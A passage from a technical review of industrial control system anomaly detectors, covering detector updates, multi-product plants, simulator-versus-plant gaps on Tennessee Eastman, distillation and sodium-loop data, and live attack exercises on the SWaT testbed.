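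Scores can be informative even when the threshold is useless. With the original reference, GDN had an AUC of 0.814 on SWaT and NSIBF had 0.836, so attack samples usually scored higher than normal ones even though most normal samples were above the threshold.

### Why updates can make detection worse

One remedy is to update the detector with recent data. Shi and colleagues tested a limited form of this, recalculating μ and Σ every hour from the residuals of a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. They left the prediction models unchanged. To avoid learning from an attack, the system skipped an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores were unusually high. It could skip at most 24 updates in a row.

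The table gives the AUC with the original reference and, in brackets, the change after these updates.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 (−0.012) | 0.450 (+0.335) | 0.889 (−0.054) |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 (+0.073) | 0.458 (+0.316) | 0.897 (−0.086) |
| TranAD | 0.428 (−0.037) | 0.583 (+0.204) | 0.907 (−0.063) |
| NSIBF | 0.836 (−0.002) | 0.886 (−0.063) | 0.838 (−0.013) |
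| GeCo | 0.887 (−0.369) | 0.675 (−0.097) | 0.865 (−0.003) |

Updating improved only four of the fifteen combinations. It helped most where the old reference had made the scores nearly useless, and it made every detector worse on HAI, where normal behaviour had hardly changed.

Shi and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell, without attack labels, when an update is worthwhile. They took the median energy in each hour, then the median of those hourly values, and divided it by p/2. They recommended an update if the result was above 10 and none if it was below 3. The four detectors whose thresholds failed on SWaT scored between 62.5 and 8,710, while GeCo scored 0.18. The mean AUC over all fifteen combinations was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere and 0.809 with updates only where this rule recommended them. They had used GDN's results to choose the limits of 3 and 10,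 and without GDN the three means were 0.759, 0.747 and 0.805.

An operator could not get the same result just by copying the rule, because the rule uses the whole test recording, including hours after the decision to update. The rule also worked poorly on short recordings from a batch distillation plant. Of 17 recordings for which it recommended an update, results improved on five, got worse on eight and changed little on four.

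The effect on alarms was larger than one would expect from the AUC. The next table shows the share of normal samples flagged on SWaT, followed by the share of attack samples detected. Only the threshold follows the last 12 hours of scores in the middle column, while both the threshold and the reference do in the last column.

| Detector | No updates | Threshold only | Threshold and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
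| GDN | 79.6% / 93.3% | 10.4% / 16.4% | 1.3% / 35.1% |
| FuSAGNet | 79.2% / 94.6% | 2.0% / 19.5% | 1.4% / 71.2% |
| TranAD | 78.3% / 93.4% | 2.2% / 1.0% | 2.1% / 7.1% |
| NSIBF | 80.3% / 94.1% | 3.3% / 71.1% | 4.7% / 40.2% |
| GeCo | 1.3% / 68.8% | 0.7% / 16.2% | 1.2% / 5.2% |

Updating both the model and the threshold greatly improved FuSAGNet. NSIBF needed only a new threshold, and GeCo needed no update. Updating both for GeCo cut its detection rate from 68.8% to 5.2% of attack samples but hardly changed its false-positive rate, so an operator who watched only the false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

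As with the 12-hour ranking described earlier, much of the damage comes from SWaT's ten-hour attack, which can fill most of the window. Skipping updates when alarms are frequent raised FuSAGNet's AUC from 0.709 to 0.920 but made no difference to TranAD or GeCo. This safeguard works only if the detector flags the attack, and data from an attack that outlasts the limit of 24 skipped updates can still enter the reference.

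A slow change might never trigger the safeguard. Suppose a false level reading drifts from the true level by 1 mm an hour. The middle of the 12-hour window is about seven hours old, so the reading differs from the updated average by only 7 or 8 mm, below a 10 mm threshold. After ten days, the reading would be wrong by 240 mm. A fixed reference would have raised an alarm after about ten hours, but it would also have done so for a harmless change of the same size. Retraining the whole model on recent records carries a similar risk because, as Ozbek and colleagues point out, attack samples in the training data can weaken the boundary between normal and abnormal readings.

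A person can decide which changes to accept. In DAICS, a technician who recognises a false alarm reports it, and the system adds the new actuator combination to its list or adjusts the last layers of its neural network. The adjustment takes less than half a second on SWaT. It reduced false alarms from 1,251 to 645 on SWaT and from 684 to 226 on WADI. But at 6.6 checks an hour on SWaT, technicians would make almost 29,000 checks in six months, whereas Ahmed and colleagues proposed a target of fewer than one false alarm in that time. Abdelaty and colleagues also chose the DAICS settings that gave the best F1, so an operator without labelled attacks might need even more checks.

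The method assumes that the technician can tell a false alarm from a real one. This is reasonable when someone has just replaced a valve and recorded it, but less so when a gradual change has no known cause. A technician who handles an alarm every nine minutes may also start approving alarms as false too readily, and each mistaken approval would make the detector less likely to detect the same attack again.

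### Why better predictions may not catch more attacks

An update that makes a model more accurate can weaken detection. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to GDN and trained it only to predict normal HAI data better. The mean squared prediction error on normal data fell by 27.3%. But when they recalculated the reference for the improved model, the share of attack samples detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 67.1% to 50.4%. That share rose to 72.1% when they kept the original model's reference.

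A more accurate model may make normal samples look more like attacks because its residuals in training are smaller, which makes the score more sensitive to any later change. If an improvement reduces a residual's standard deviation from 2 mm to 1 mm, and normal operation later shifts that residual by 4 mm, the shift adds 2 to the energy under the old reference and 8 under the new one. In one HAI recording, the 99th percentile of the energies of normal samples rose from 171 to between 1,511 and 2,017 with the recalculated reference. Shi and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but did not separate it from other possible causes.

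The same change to GDN on SWaT reduced the prediction error by 15.6% but also lowered the AUC from 0.764 to 0.664. When both references were calculated from normal test data, which an operator would not have in advance, the two models had almost equal AUCs, at 0.907 and 0.904. Prediction error on old normal data is therefore a poor criterion for accepting an update. An operator would also have to check how the new scores behave on recent normal data and, if possible, on some examples of attacks.

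### Plants with several products

Many plants switch regularly between products or operating modes, so they have no single normal state to learn. Ahmed and colleagues note that the public SWaT data cover only one of that plant's modes. As with the autoclave in warm and cold rooms, training on all modes reduces false alarms but widens the range of behaviour that the detector accepts.

Suppose a reactor runs at about 120 °C for product A and 150 °C for product B. A crude model trained on both might accept everything from 120 to 150 °C. A more accurate model would learn that temperatures cluster around those two values and flag 135 °C. Neither would flag 150 °C when the plant was supposed to be making product A, because 150 °C is normal in the combined record and detecting the problem requires information about the intended product.

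In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) tested this on an extended version of the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They ran the plant in three modes, making its two products in ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90. They trained one autoencoder on all three modes and a separate one on each, all with the same architecture and 52 variables. Each detection threshold was the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on normal data.

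On 28 types of simulated fault, the separate models did moderately better than the combined model, with an average F1 of 0.532 versus 0.464 and an AUC of 0.722 versus 0.681. The difference was much larger when the plant switched to another mode without notice. The separate models flagged every such run, while the combined model flagged as few as two of nine runs for some switches.

The second test partly reflects the information each detector had. The combined model had learned all three modes as normal and had no information about which one was intended, so it was unlikely to flag a switch between them. The separate models needed someone to specify which product the plant was supposed to be making. If nobody updated that label, they would also flag every legitimate switch, so the same 100% could be a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The runs were mode changes rather than attacks, although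 an attacker who pushed a plant into the wrong mode could produce similar readings.

Training a separate model for each product divides the training data, which leaves little for a product that the plant makes only a few days a year. Readings during a changeover may not fit the model for either product. With a reading every three minutes, a threshold at the 95th percentile would produce about 24 false alarms a day even if nothing drifted.

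Islam and Carden suggest that a future version could identify the current mode from the sensor data, so nobody would have to enter it. But this could bring back the original problem. If an attacker moved the reactor from 120 to 150 °C, the system might classify the plant as making product B, select that product's model and detect no anomaly. The mode label protects against this attack only if it comes from a source other than the sensor readings, such as the production schedule.

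## Do results from a simulator hold on a real plant?

A detector that does well on a simulator often does much worse on a real plant. Two comparisons from 2026 found this with different detectors, plants and measures. In one, however, the older statistical methods kept most of their performance. Neither comparison isolates the effect of simulation, because each used a simulator of one process and a real plant that runs a different process.

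### What a simulator computes and leaves out

A process simulator calculates a plant's behaviour from equations that engineers write, instead of learning it from records. For the tank in the earlier examples, the main equation is a mass balance, in which the change in volume equals the inflow minus the outflow. With a floor area of 1.5 square metres and an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by 27.8 mm a minute, the same figure the analyst got by averaging the records. A simulator can also calculate what happens when someone opens the emergency drain, even if nobody has done so before, provided its developers know the drain's capacity. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant that its operators keep up to date with that plant's measurements.

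Simulating distillation, which separates liquids by their boiling points, takes many more equations. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, treat a laboratory column as 12 stacked stages, the lowest being the heated vessel. For each stage, the simulator balances the material and energy flowing in and out, and calculates which vapour would be in equilibrium with the liquid. The user specifies the pressure, the heat supplied and the share of the condensed liquid to withdraw. The simulator solves all the equations together at each time step and returns the temperature, flows and composition at every stage.

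These equations omit some of the plant's behaviour. Werner and colleagues ignore the vapour held in the column, treat heat losses from the column as constant and leave out the pressure controller. They could not simulate foaming, sensor noise or sensor drift. On the real column, gas bubbles passing through a flow meter caused spikes in its readings. At low flow, liquid probably ran down the packing in rivulets, which the temperature sensors did not fully capture.

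A simulator can include random noise, a wearing valve or an operator who changes setpoints, but its developers have to decide in advance what each looks like, so a detector tested on simulated data is tested only on the irregularities they thought of.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

The best-known simulator in this field is the Tennessee Eastman process, an invented chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993 because chemical companies do not release their process data, as Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues explain in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*. Researchers have used it ever since to test control methods and anomaly detectors.

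A common version of the data has 53 variables, recorded every three minutes. It includes 500 runs of normal operation and 500 runs of each of 20 types of fault, and each run starts from different random values. The test runs last 48 hours.

Almost any detector scores well on these data. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 neural methods, and all of them had F1 scores between 0.907 and 0.970. An untrained network with random weights scored 0.933 and ranked 11th.

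Seven of the trained methods had the same F1 as the untrained network to four decimal places, 0.9333. Such different methods would be unlikely to agree so closely if each had learned something about the plant. A detector that flagged every sample would get this score if seven-eighths of the test samples were abnormal, so these eight methods may have done little more than flag everything. Hartung and colleagues suggested that the high scores could be due to the synthetic faults, and expected real data to be considerably harder.

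A later paper, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026), lists several reasons for caution. The simulated faults are sudden, lasting changes, so they leave a strong signal throughout a run. The standard data cover only one operating point, whereas real plants change products and loads. The simulated control system is also simpler than many real ones. Years of tuning on the same few faults have probably inflated the scores. The paper cites a review in which only 12% of the methods had been applied to real industrial data.

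### Thirty detectors on a distillation plant

Hartung and colleagues then ran 30 methods, 26 neural and four classical, on the Tennessee Eastman data and on data from a real distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich's Straubing campus. The plant is small, with two columns that can process about five tonnes a year, but it has 11 automatic controllers and ran for hours or days at a time.

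The researchers used three sets of recordings. In the first, the plant distilled only water. In the second, it separated water from n-butanol, an industrial alcohol. In the third, it purified a fuel additive called OME while chemical reactions continued inside the column. The recordings include clogging, overheating, unstable liquid levels, faulty instruments and operator errors. Some occurred on their own, and the researchers caused the others deliberately.

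Every method went through the same preparation, tuning and testing, with a 24-hour limit on computing time. The table shows F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all thresholds.

| Data | Mean F1 | Best F1 | Mean AUPRC | Best AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman (simulated) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.961 |
| Fuel additive | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 | 0.597 |
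| Butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 | 0.445 |
| Water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 | 0.323 |

The plant results look even weaker next to what a useless detector would score. Abnormal samples make up 36% of the test data for the fuel additive, 41% for butanol and 25% for water. Under the ordinary definitions, random scores have an AUPRC about equal to that share, and the mean AUPRC was lower than this for both butanol and water. Flagging every sample would give an F1 of about 0.58 on the butanol data, above the mean of 0.538. Hartung and colleagues used versions of both measures that compare whole intervals, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that the typical method learned little that helped on the butanol and water data.

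No method was best throughout. The supporting information by Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) gives every method's score, and the table shows the F1 rank out of 30 for four methods.

| Method | Tennessee Eastman | Fuel additive | Butanol and water | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-VAE (a recurrent variational autoencoder) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 13 |
| LSTM-2S2-P (a recurrent forecaster) | 28 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
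| GDN | 16 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| PCA | 19 | 22 | 13 | 5 |

An engineer who used the simulator to choose a method would have picked LSTM-VAE and rejected LSTM-2S2-P. That decision would have been good for the fuel additive but poor for the other two processes. A method's rank also depends on the measure used. On the fuel additive, GenAD came 29th by F1 but first by AUPRC.

Hartung and colleagues conclude that neural methods outperform classical ones on real data. The best neural method had a higher F1 than the best classical one on each of the three sets, by an average of 0.052. But this compares the best of 26 neural methods with the best of four classical ones, and a larger group is more likely to include a high score by luck. The supporting information also gives averages by type of method. The classical methods had a mean F1 of 0.548, in the middle of the five neural types, which ranged from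 0.482 to 0.564. The classical methods also had the highest mean AUPRC of any type.

### Why the plant was harder

Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, gradual faults and automatic control. Sensor noise is roughly 0.1% in the simulation and 0.5% to 2% on the plant. If these figures are standard deviations, a 7.8 mm discrepancy in a tank level of 1,000 mm would be almost eight standard deviations in the simulation but only 0.4 to 1.6 on the plant.

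Automatic control can hide a fault by correcting its effect. Suppose a controller holds the level in a tank at 700 mm and a pipe below the tank starts to leak. The controller opens the inlet further, so the level hardly moves while the inflow rises. A detector that monitored only the level would have almost nothing to flag. Hartung and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the controller's commands as well as the quantities they control. They also expect a trade-off between fast and reliable detection, because faults in a distillation column take 10 to 60 minutes to develop.

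Abnormal samples in the training data could also have lowered the scores. Hartung and colleagues report that such samples make up 20% of the training data for water, 24% for butanol and 4% for the fuel additive, although Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the training runs as free of anomalies. If the detectors did train on faults, they may have learned to treat them as normal, as the detectors in the SWaT contamination experiment did. The fuel additive has the lowest reported share of abnormal samples and the best scores, but three sets of recordings are too few to establish a connection.

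Hartung and colleagues rule out labelling errors as a cause because they know when each anomaly began and ended. That is true of the faults they introduced, but Muraleedharan and colleagues describe finding the naturally occurring ones by looking through the data and applying thresholds based partly on the operator's experience. This leaves some room for error about when a gradual fault began.

The distillation recordings are part of *NoBOOM*, which Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) present as the first collection of real chemical process data for anomaly detection. It also includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. BASF does not disclose every detail of that process, so researchers are less likely to work out the cause of an odd alarm there than at the university plants.

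A third part of the collection comes from a laboratory batch distillation column at RPTU Kaiserslautern. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, ran 119 experiments on it and caused faults in many. They paired most of the faulty runs with a fault-free run, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a fault from ordinary variation. In preliminary tests, methods that had done extremely well on Tennessee Eastman did very poorly on this column. Arweiler and colleagues explain that simulated data come from a model that reflects only some features of a real process, so they remain essentially deterministic even with artificial noise added.

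### The same disturbances on a simulator and a sodium loop

All these recordings contain faults, whereas an attacker can choose a change that looks plausible. Blakely therefore applied artificial attacks to normal records from the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with 53 channels, and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143. The 11 detectors belong to four families:

- The classical family consists of PCA, an isolation forest, a related statistical test called Hotelling's T² and a change-point detector, which looks for abrupt changes.
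- The neural family has an autoencoder and a recurrent forecaster.
- The dependency family has two detectors that learn which readings normally go together.
- The causal family has three detectors that try to learn which readings influence which others.

Blakely defined each disturbance once and applied it to both processes. Each definition specifies the type of change, such as an offset, added noise or a replay of earlier readings, and the roles of the instruments, such as a flow that will oscillate and a pressure that should respond. A separate file lists the instruments that can fill each role on each process. Two of the nine disturbances need equipment that the simulated plant lacks, which leaves seven for the comparison.

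The size of a change depends on the instrument. If ℓ is the bottom of a channel's allowed range and S is the width of that range, Blakely draws a value

x = ℓ + S·b

where b is a random number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on that interval. The mean of b matches the channel's normal average. At the mildest of the four severity levels, its spread matches the channel's normal variation too. At the second level, the standard deviation is normally one-sixth of the range, whatever the channel. On one simulated channel, normal readings had a standard deviation of about 5% of the range, so the second level spread the values more than three times as widely while keeping them within limits. The third level pushes values towards the limits and the fourth allows them to go beyond.

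An ordinary limit alarm could not replace the detectors. On the sodium loop it raised no false alarms, but it detected nothing at the first two severity levels. Even at the most severe level, its median detection rate was 10.9% of samples for the disturbances it could check.

The next table gives the share of disturbed samples detected at the second level, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. Each cell shows the result for the best detector in the family, first on the simulator and then on the sodium loop. The table omits replay because the best detection rate was 0.00 in every family on both processes.

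| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Coordinated change that respects the physics | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
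| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |

On the sodium loop, the classical family still detected every sample of five disturbances and did worse only on the oscillating flow. The neural family fell much further. Its best result on sensor drift dropped from 1.00 on the simulator to 0.10 on the loop, and it never exceeded 0.12 on any disturbance there. An engineer who saw only the simulator results for sensor drift would have rated all four families equally.

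Poor results on the simulator predicted results on the plant better than good ones did. Of the 28 combinations of disturbance and family, counting replay, eight had a rate below 0.5 on the simulator, and all eight had a rate of 0.12 or less on the sodium loop. Of the other 20, only eight reached 0.5 on the sodium loop. The pattern is rough, since replay accounts for four of the eight poor simulator results and the same few detectors recur.

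The classical figures are somewhat flattering. Each cell shows the family's best detector for that disturbance, and an operator who had to choose one in advance might not choose the right one. The classical best is also picked from four detectors, and the neural best from only two. An attack can still be noticed when a detector flags a low share of samples. An hour contains 120 samples, so a detector that scores every sample and catches 10% of them would flag about 12 in an hour during an attack, compared with an average of 0.12 false alarms in a normal hour.

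Hartung and colleagues found that the best neural methods scored slightly higher than the best classical ones, whereas Blakely found that neural methods scored far lower. The two studies used different detectors, measures and kinds of anomaly, so they do not settle which family an operator should prefer. Both found that a high score on Tennessee Eastman is a poor predictor of the score on a plant.

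### Why a detector of change can miss an offset

Some failures come from how a detector computes its score, not from simulation. Blakely's change-point detector scores how much consecutive readings differ, how much those differences change and how much the readings have varied recently. Suppose a tank's level reads 600, 602, 601 and 603 mm, and an attacker adds 50 mm to each value. The readings become 650, 652, 651 and 653 mm, but the differences are still +2, −1 and +2. Only the jump at the start and the return at the end would affect the score, and an attacker could make both gradual.

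The coordinated change that respects the physics uses such an offset. On the sodium loop, the change-point detector's AUC for this change was 0.500 at all four severity levels, no better than guessing. On the simulator, its AUC was within 0.001 of 0.500 at the first three levels. At the fourth it was 0.445, which the offset does not explain.

A frozen sensor gave an even lower AUC. Blakely could apply two of the disturbances only to the sodium loop, and one of these holds sensors at a fixed, abnormal value. A healthy sensor always fluctuates a little, so the frozen one varied less than normal, and the change-point detector had an AUC of about 0.44. PCA, which compares the values themselves, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same disturbance. The change-point detector also had an AUC of 1.000 on four other disturbances, so its average alone would not have shown this weakness. Blakely's results suggest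 running a few lightweight detectors that do not all measure the same thing.

### How far the rankings carried over

Even if detection rates fall, a simulator could still help in choosing between detectors. Blakely ranked the detectors on the simulator and on the sodium loop, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the coefficient was 0.54, and about 22% of the pairs of detectors changed order.

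This is weak evidence, because it rests on ten detectors and seven disturbances. If the two orders were unrelated, average agreement this strong over the five false-positive rates Blakely examined would occur about one time in 41. But the ranking combined all four severity levels. At the second level alone, agreement was weaker and would occur by chance about one time in six. Blakely concludes only that the association is positive.

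The type of disturbance affected the detectors' ranking more than the process did. The median coefficient was 0.60 between the two processes under the same disturbance, but only 0.42 between two disturbances on the sodium loop and 0.48 between two on the simulator. This may help explain why Hartung and colleagues found such unstable rankings, since each of their processes had its own faults. An operator who uses a simulator to choose a detector should therefore consider which attacks to simulate at least as carefully as how realistic the simulated plant is.

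### What the comparison cannot separate

Blakely compared a simulated chemical plant with a real sodium loop, so the two systems differ in far more than whether they are simulated. The disturbed channels are all temperatures, pressures, flows and similar quantities, or commands that affect them, which makes the comparison fairer. However, most of the detectors also monitored the simulator's chemical measurements, which have no counterpart in the sodium loop.

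The disturbances may also have been easier to detect on one process. At the second severity level, their spread is the same fraction of every channel's range, but normal variation differs between channels. The disturbance is more than three times as wide as normal variation if readings normally have a standard deviation of 5% of the range, but only 1.4 times as wide if the standard deviation is 12%. Detection could therefore be lower on the sodium loop because the disturbance is smaller relative to normal variation, rather than because of simulation.

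The detectors' settings were identical on both processes but did not have the same effect. Both neural detectors, PCA and the change-point detector average the 30 highest sensor scores at each moment, which covers more than half of the simulator's channels but about a fifth of the sodium loop's. Since PCA and the change-point detector are classical, this setting alone does not explain why the classical detectors did better.

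Another limitation is that Blakely wrote the disturbances into finished recordings, where no controller could respond. Suppose a tank's controller aims for 700 mm and an attacker makes the sensor read 50 mm too low. In an altered recording, the reading stays at 650 mm, which is easy to flag. On a live plant, the controller would add water until the sensor showed a normal 700 mm and the true level was 750 mm. An altered recording can also omit a clue that a live plant would give, because changing a valve to open in the data does not raise the recorded level. Blakely leaves open whether altering recordings makes detection easier or harder overall. Running the simulator with its controllers active would have answered this for the simulated plant.

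The sodium loop was also unusually steady. Blakely divided its record into 2,796 segments and classified 96.4% of them as steady operation and none as start-up or shutdown. PCA suits such data because the relations between readings hardly change. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better than classical ones on a plant that often starts up, shuts down or switches products, but the record contains too few changes to test this.

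The test period also fell within the training period, so the results do not include the effects of later drift. Most of the old thresholds performed badly on SWaT, so a detector in its second year could do far worse than Blakely's results suggest. None of the disturbances adapted to the detector, as a capable attacker might.

### Simulating the same plant

A fairer test would compare a real plant with a simulation of that same plant. Werner and colleagues have produced most of the data for such a test by simulating the batch distillation experiments of Arweiler and colleagues. They simulated 115 of the 119 experiments. In the other four, the liquid separated into two layers, which their equations do not cover.

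Werner and colleagues used a single fault-free experiment to adjust the simulator, mainly by changing how much heat the column's glass and steel absorb. For the remaining runs, they entered only the starting mixture and the operating conditions, such as heat and pressure, and did not change the column's parameters. The simulator predicted the main course of these runs well, including one with about a third of the heat input. In the run used for adjustment, the simulated changes moved up the column somewhat too fast. They attribute this mainly to the simulator's simplified treatment of flow and heat storage.

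The simulator reproduced 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies, all caused by changes to settings such as heat, pressure or the share of liquid returned to the column. It closely matched the plant's response to a change in heat. For a change in the share of returned liquid, it predicted the recovery well but underestimated the size of the response. It was least accurate when the pressure changed, because the model did not include the real pressure controller. Werner and colleagues simulated only undisturbed operation for 43 runs with other anomalies, such as foaming or faulty sensor data.

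These gaps matter for simulating attacks. A malicious setpoint change resembles the anomalies the simulator handled well. A false sensor reading is easy to write into the simulated output, but its effects depend on how the controllers react, so a simulator without controllers would have the same weakness as Blakely's altered recordings.

Simulators remain necessary because many tests are unacceptable on a real plant. Werner and colleagues note that safety, regulation and cost generally rule out deliberately causing anomalies in industry. Hartung and colleagues say that severe equipment failures and chains of faults are difficult or unsafe to reproduce even on a pilot plant. A simulator can run the same overheating reactor a thousand times, opening one valve a second later each time, without damaging a real reactor. It can also supply the start-ups and shutdowns missing from the sodium loop's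 record.

A simulation also gives values for quantities that the plant's sensors do not measure. The distillation simulator calculates the composition of the liquid at every stage, but the researchers measured it in only two vessels. In one experiment, the simulator predicted a brief change in composition that the real measurements were too infrequent to show. A developer could use such results to decide where another sensor would help.

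Werner and colleagues hope to use the paired data to make simulations more realistic. A machine-learning model could learn how the real recordings differ from the simulated ones, then add similar noise and irregularities to simulations of unrecorded events. The model would have real examples of ordinary sensor noise, but none of how a sensor behaves during an explosion or a severe leak. Werner and colleagues left this step and detector testing to future work, so their data do not yet show how much of the drop in detector performance between simulator and plant comes from simulation itself.

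## What does a test on a physical testbed add?

A live test on a physical testbed shows whether an attack changes the process, how soon a detector raises an alarm and whether the detector keeps working when its data supply fails. Such tests have exposed errors that tests on recorded data missed. Live tests are weaker evidence about false alarms because they last only days or weeks. They are also weak evidence about other plants, since detectors that worked well on one testbed have done badly on another at the same university.

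### How SWaT, WADI and HAI are built

SWaT is a small but complete water treatment plant. Raw water enters a tank in the first stage, receives chemicals in the second and passes through fine filters in the third. Ultraviolet light removes chlorine in the fourth stage, and reverse osmosis removes dissolved impurities in the fifth. The sixth stage stores the clean water or returns it to the first tank. Each stage has its own PLC.

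Raman and colleagues describe three levels of communication in SWaT. The lowest links each PLC to its sensors and actuators, the next links the PLCs to one another, and the highest links the PLCs to the operators' workstation and the historian. A detector that reads the historian therefore receives each value only after it has passed through a PLC, where an attacker may have changed it.

According to Abdelaty and colleagues, WADI consists of a supply grid, a distribution grid that fills six consumer tanks, and a return grid that collects the excess water. Each grid has its own PLC. Both testbeds use real water, pumps and valves, but WADI's six tanks stand in for the consumers.

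HAI is partly simulated. Its physical equipment includes a small boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment unit, all with industrial controllers. A simulator connects them as if they were parts of a power-generation system too large for a laboratory. If an attack slows the turbine, the change in speed is physical, with real delays and sensor noise, but the resulting loss of power is calculated. HAI therefore tests a detector on real controllers, but its simulated part has the same weaknesses as any other simulator.

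Most detectors described as "tested on SWaT" were tested on recorded data and never connected to the plant. The live experiments of Raman and colleagues are among the exceptions. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) infers that almost all papers using SWaT rely on its first recording, although they rarely say which version they used.

### How the plant responds to an attack

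On a physical testbed, a single false reading can cause real changes elsewhere in the plant. *MAD-GAN* (2019) describes an attack on WADI in which a level sensor falsely reported that the raw-water tank was low. The PLC switched on the intake pump and cut off the supply to the distribution grid. The grid kept supplying the consumer tanks, so the levels in its own tanks fell, although nobody had tampered with the sensors on those tanks.

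A recording of this attack contains the whole chain, whereas an altered recording like Blakely's would contain only the false reading. A detector that misses the false level might still flag the unexpected pump start or the falling levels downstream, but only a test on the recording of the real attack would show this.

Even a recording of a real attack shows only one outcome, but on a testbed researchers can repeat the attack from different starting conditions, such as a fuller tank or a different pump running. These conditions can determine whether an attack has any effect. *AICrit* (2023) describes two examples from a 2021 exercise on SWaT. One team closed the inlet valve of the first tank to stop it filling, but the tank was full enough that the PLC had already closed the valve. Another team planned to close the same valve once the level fell below 500 mm, but recycled water from the sixth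 stage kept the level above that.

Physical actuators also take time to move, whereas in an altered recording a valve can go from open to closed between two readings. The inlet valve that slowed with age, described earlier, originally took 7 to 9 seconds to move. *Time Constant* (2024) uses these delays to detect attacks. Its method times every on and off operation of each actuator and applies a separate CUSUM test to each type of operation. In live tests on SWaT, this detected more attacks than checking whether an operation had exceeded a time limit.

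The historian supplied data once a second in those tests, so the detector could time an eight-second movement only to within about a second. Checks on actuator timing also have to allow for wear, because a CUSUM test with a fixed reference will eventually raise an alarm as a valve slows with age.

### How quickly detectors respond

Attackers may need only minutes to cause damage, so a detection rate is of limited use without the time to detection. Raman and colleagues measured this time on the running SWaT plant by attacking single devices and several devices at once. They computed residuals with forecasting models and compared four ways of turning them into alarms: a test that assumes normally distributed residuals, a measure of how lopsided the residuals are, a measure of how irregular their order is, and CUSUM. CUSUM was the fastest and could detect attacks less than nine seconds after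 launch.

The size of the discrepancy strongly affects this time. If a constant residual r exceeds the allowance k, a CUSUM test with threshold h raises an alarm after roughly

h / (|r| − k)

time steps. With the settings used earlier for the invented tank (k = 3 mm and h = 20 mm), a residual of 50 mm a minute causes an alarm in the first minute. A residual of 7.8 mm causes one in the fifth minute and 4 mm in the twenty-first. A time under nine seconds therefore describes the attacks in the experiment as much as the detector, and a more patient attacker could take much longer to detect.

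Raman and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate with the nine-second figure, although a lower threshold would make any of the four methods faster. A useful comparison would set all four to the same false-alarm rate on normal live data, then report each method's time to detection for each attack and the attacks it missed. An average over detected attacks alone would favour a method that caught only the obvious ones.

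Whether nine seconds is fast enough depends on the process and on how long the operator takes to react. The level in a tank that fills at 27.8 mm a minute rises by only about 4 mm in that time, so an operator could still prevent an overflow. An attack that opens a circuit breaker takes effect almost immediately, so an alarm nine seconds later can only help to limit the consequences.

A live detector must also keep up with the incoming data, whereas a slow detector run on a recording only delays the results. Blakely found that the three causal detectors took longest to score the same data, but that comparison used recordings, so it did not test whether any detector could keep up with a plant.

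### When outside teams attack the plant

SUTD regularly invites outside teams to attack SWaT. The exercise began as the SUTD Security Showdown and is now called the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, or CISS. Adepu and Mathur (2018) explain in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* that the outside teams design and launch the attacks, while the defenders only raise alarms.

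The exercise in September 2021 had up to ten attacking teams from government, industry and universities. Two months beforehand, the organisers gave them a list of targets and technical details of the networks and devices. Each team had a five-hour slot and earned points for the impact of its attacks and the number of defences it bypassed. The exercise was therefore a harder test than attacks by a detector's own developers. In an earlier trial, AICrit detected all 13 attacks that its developers launched.

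AICrit uses the plant's drawings to decide which devices to model together, then learns their behaviour from data. In 2021 it detected 23 of 27 attacks, but the published detection rate is 95.83% because it excludes three of the four misses.

| Attacks counted | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 23 of 27 | 85% |
| Without the two that had no effect on the process | 23 of 25 | 92% |
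| Also without the one launched while the historian was down | 23 of 24 | 96% |

Leaving out the two ineffective attacks is reasonable, because AICrit monitors the process and they did not change it. The third exclusion is harder to justify. The attackers had disabled the historian before they falsified a flow reading, so AICrit received no data. This miss is weak evidence about the quality of its model, but an operator relying on AICrit would have had no warning of the false reading. In the remaining miss, attackers started a pump too early, which broke none of the rules AICrit had learned.

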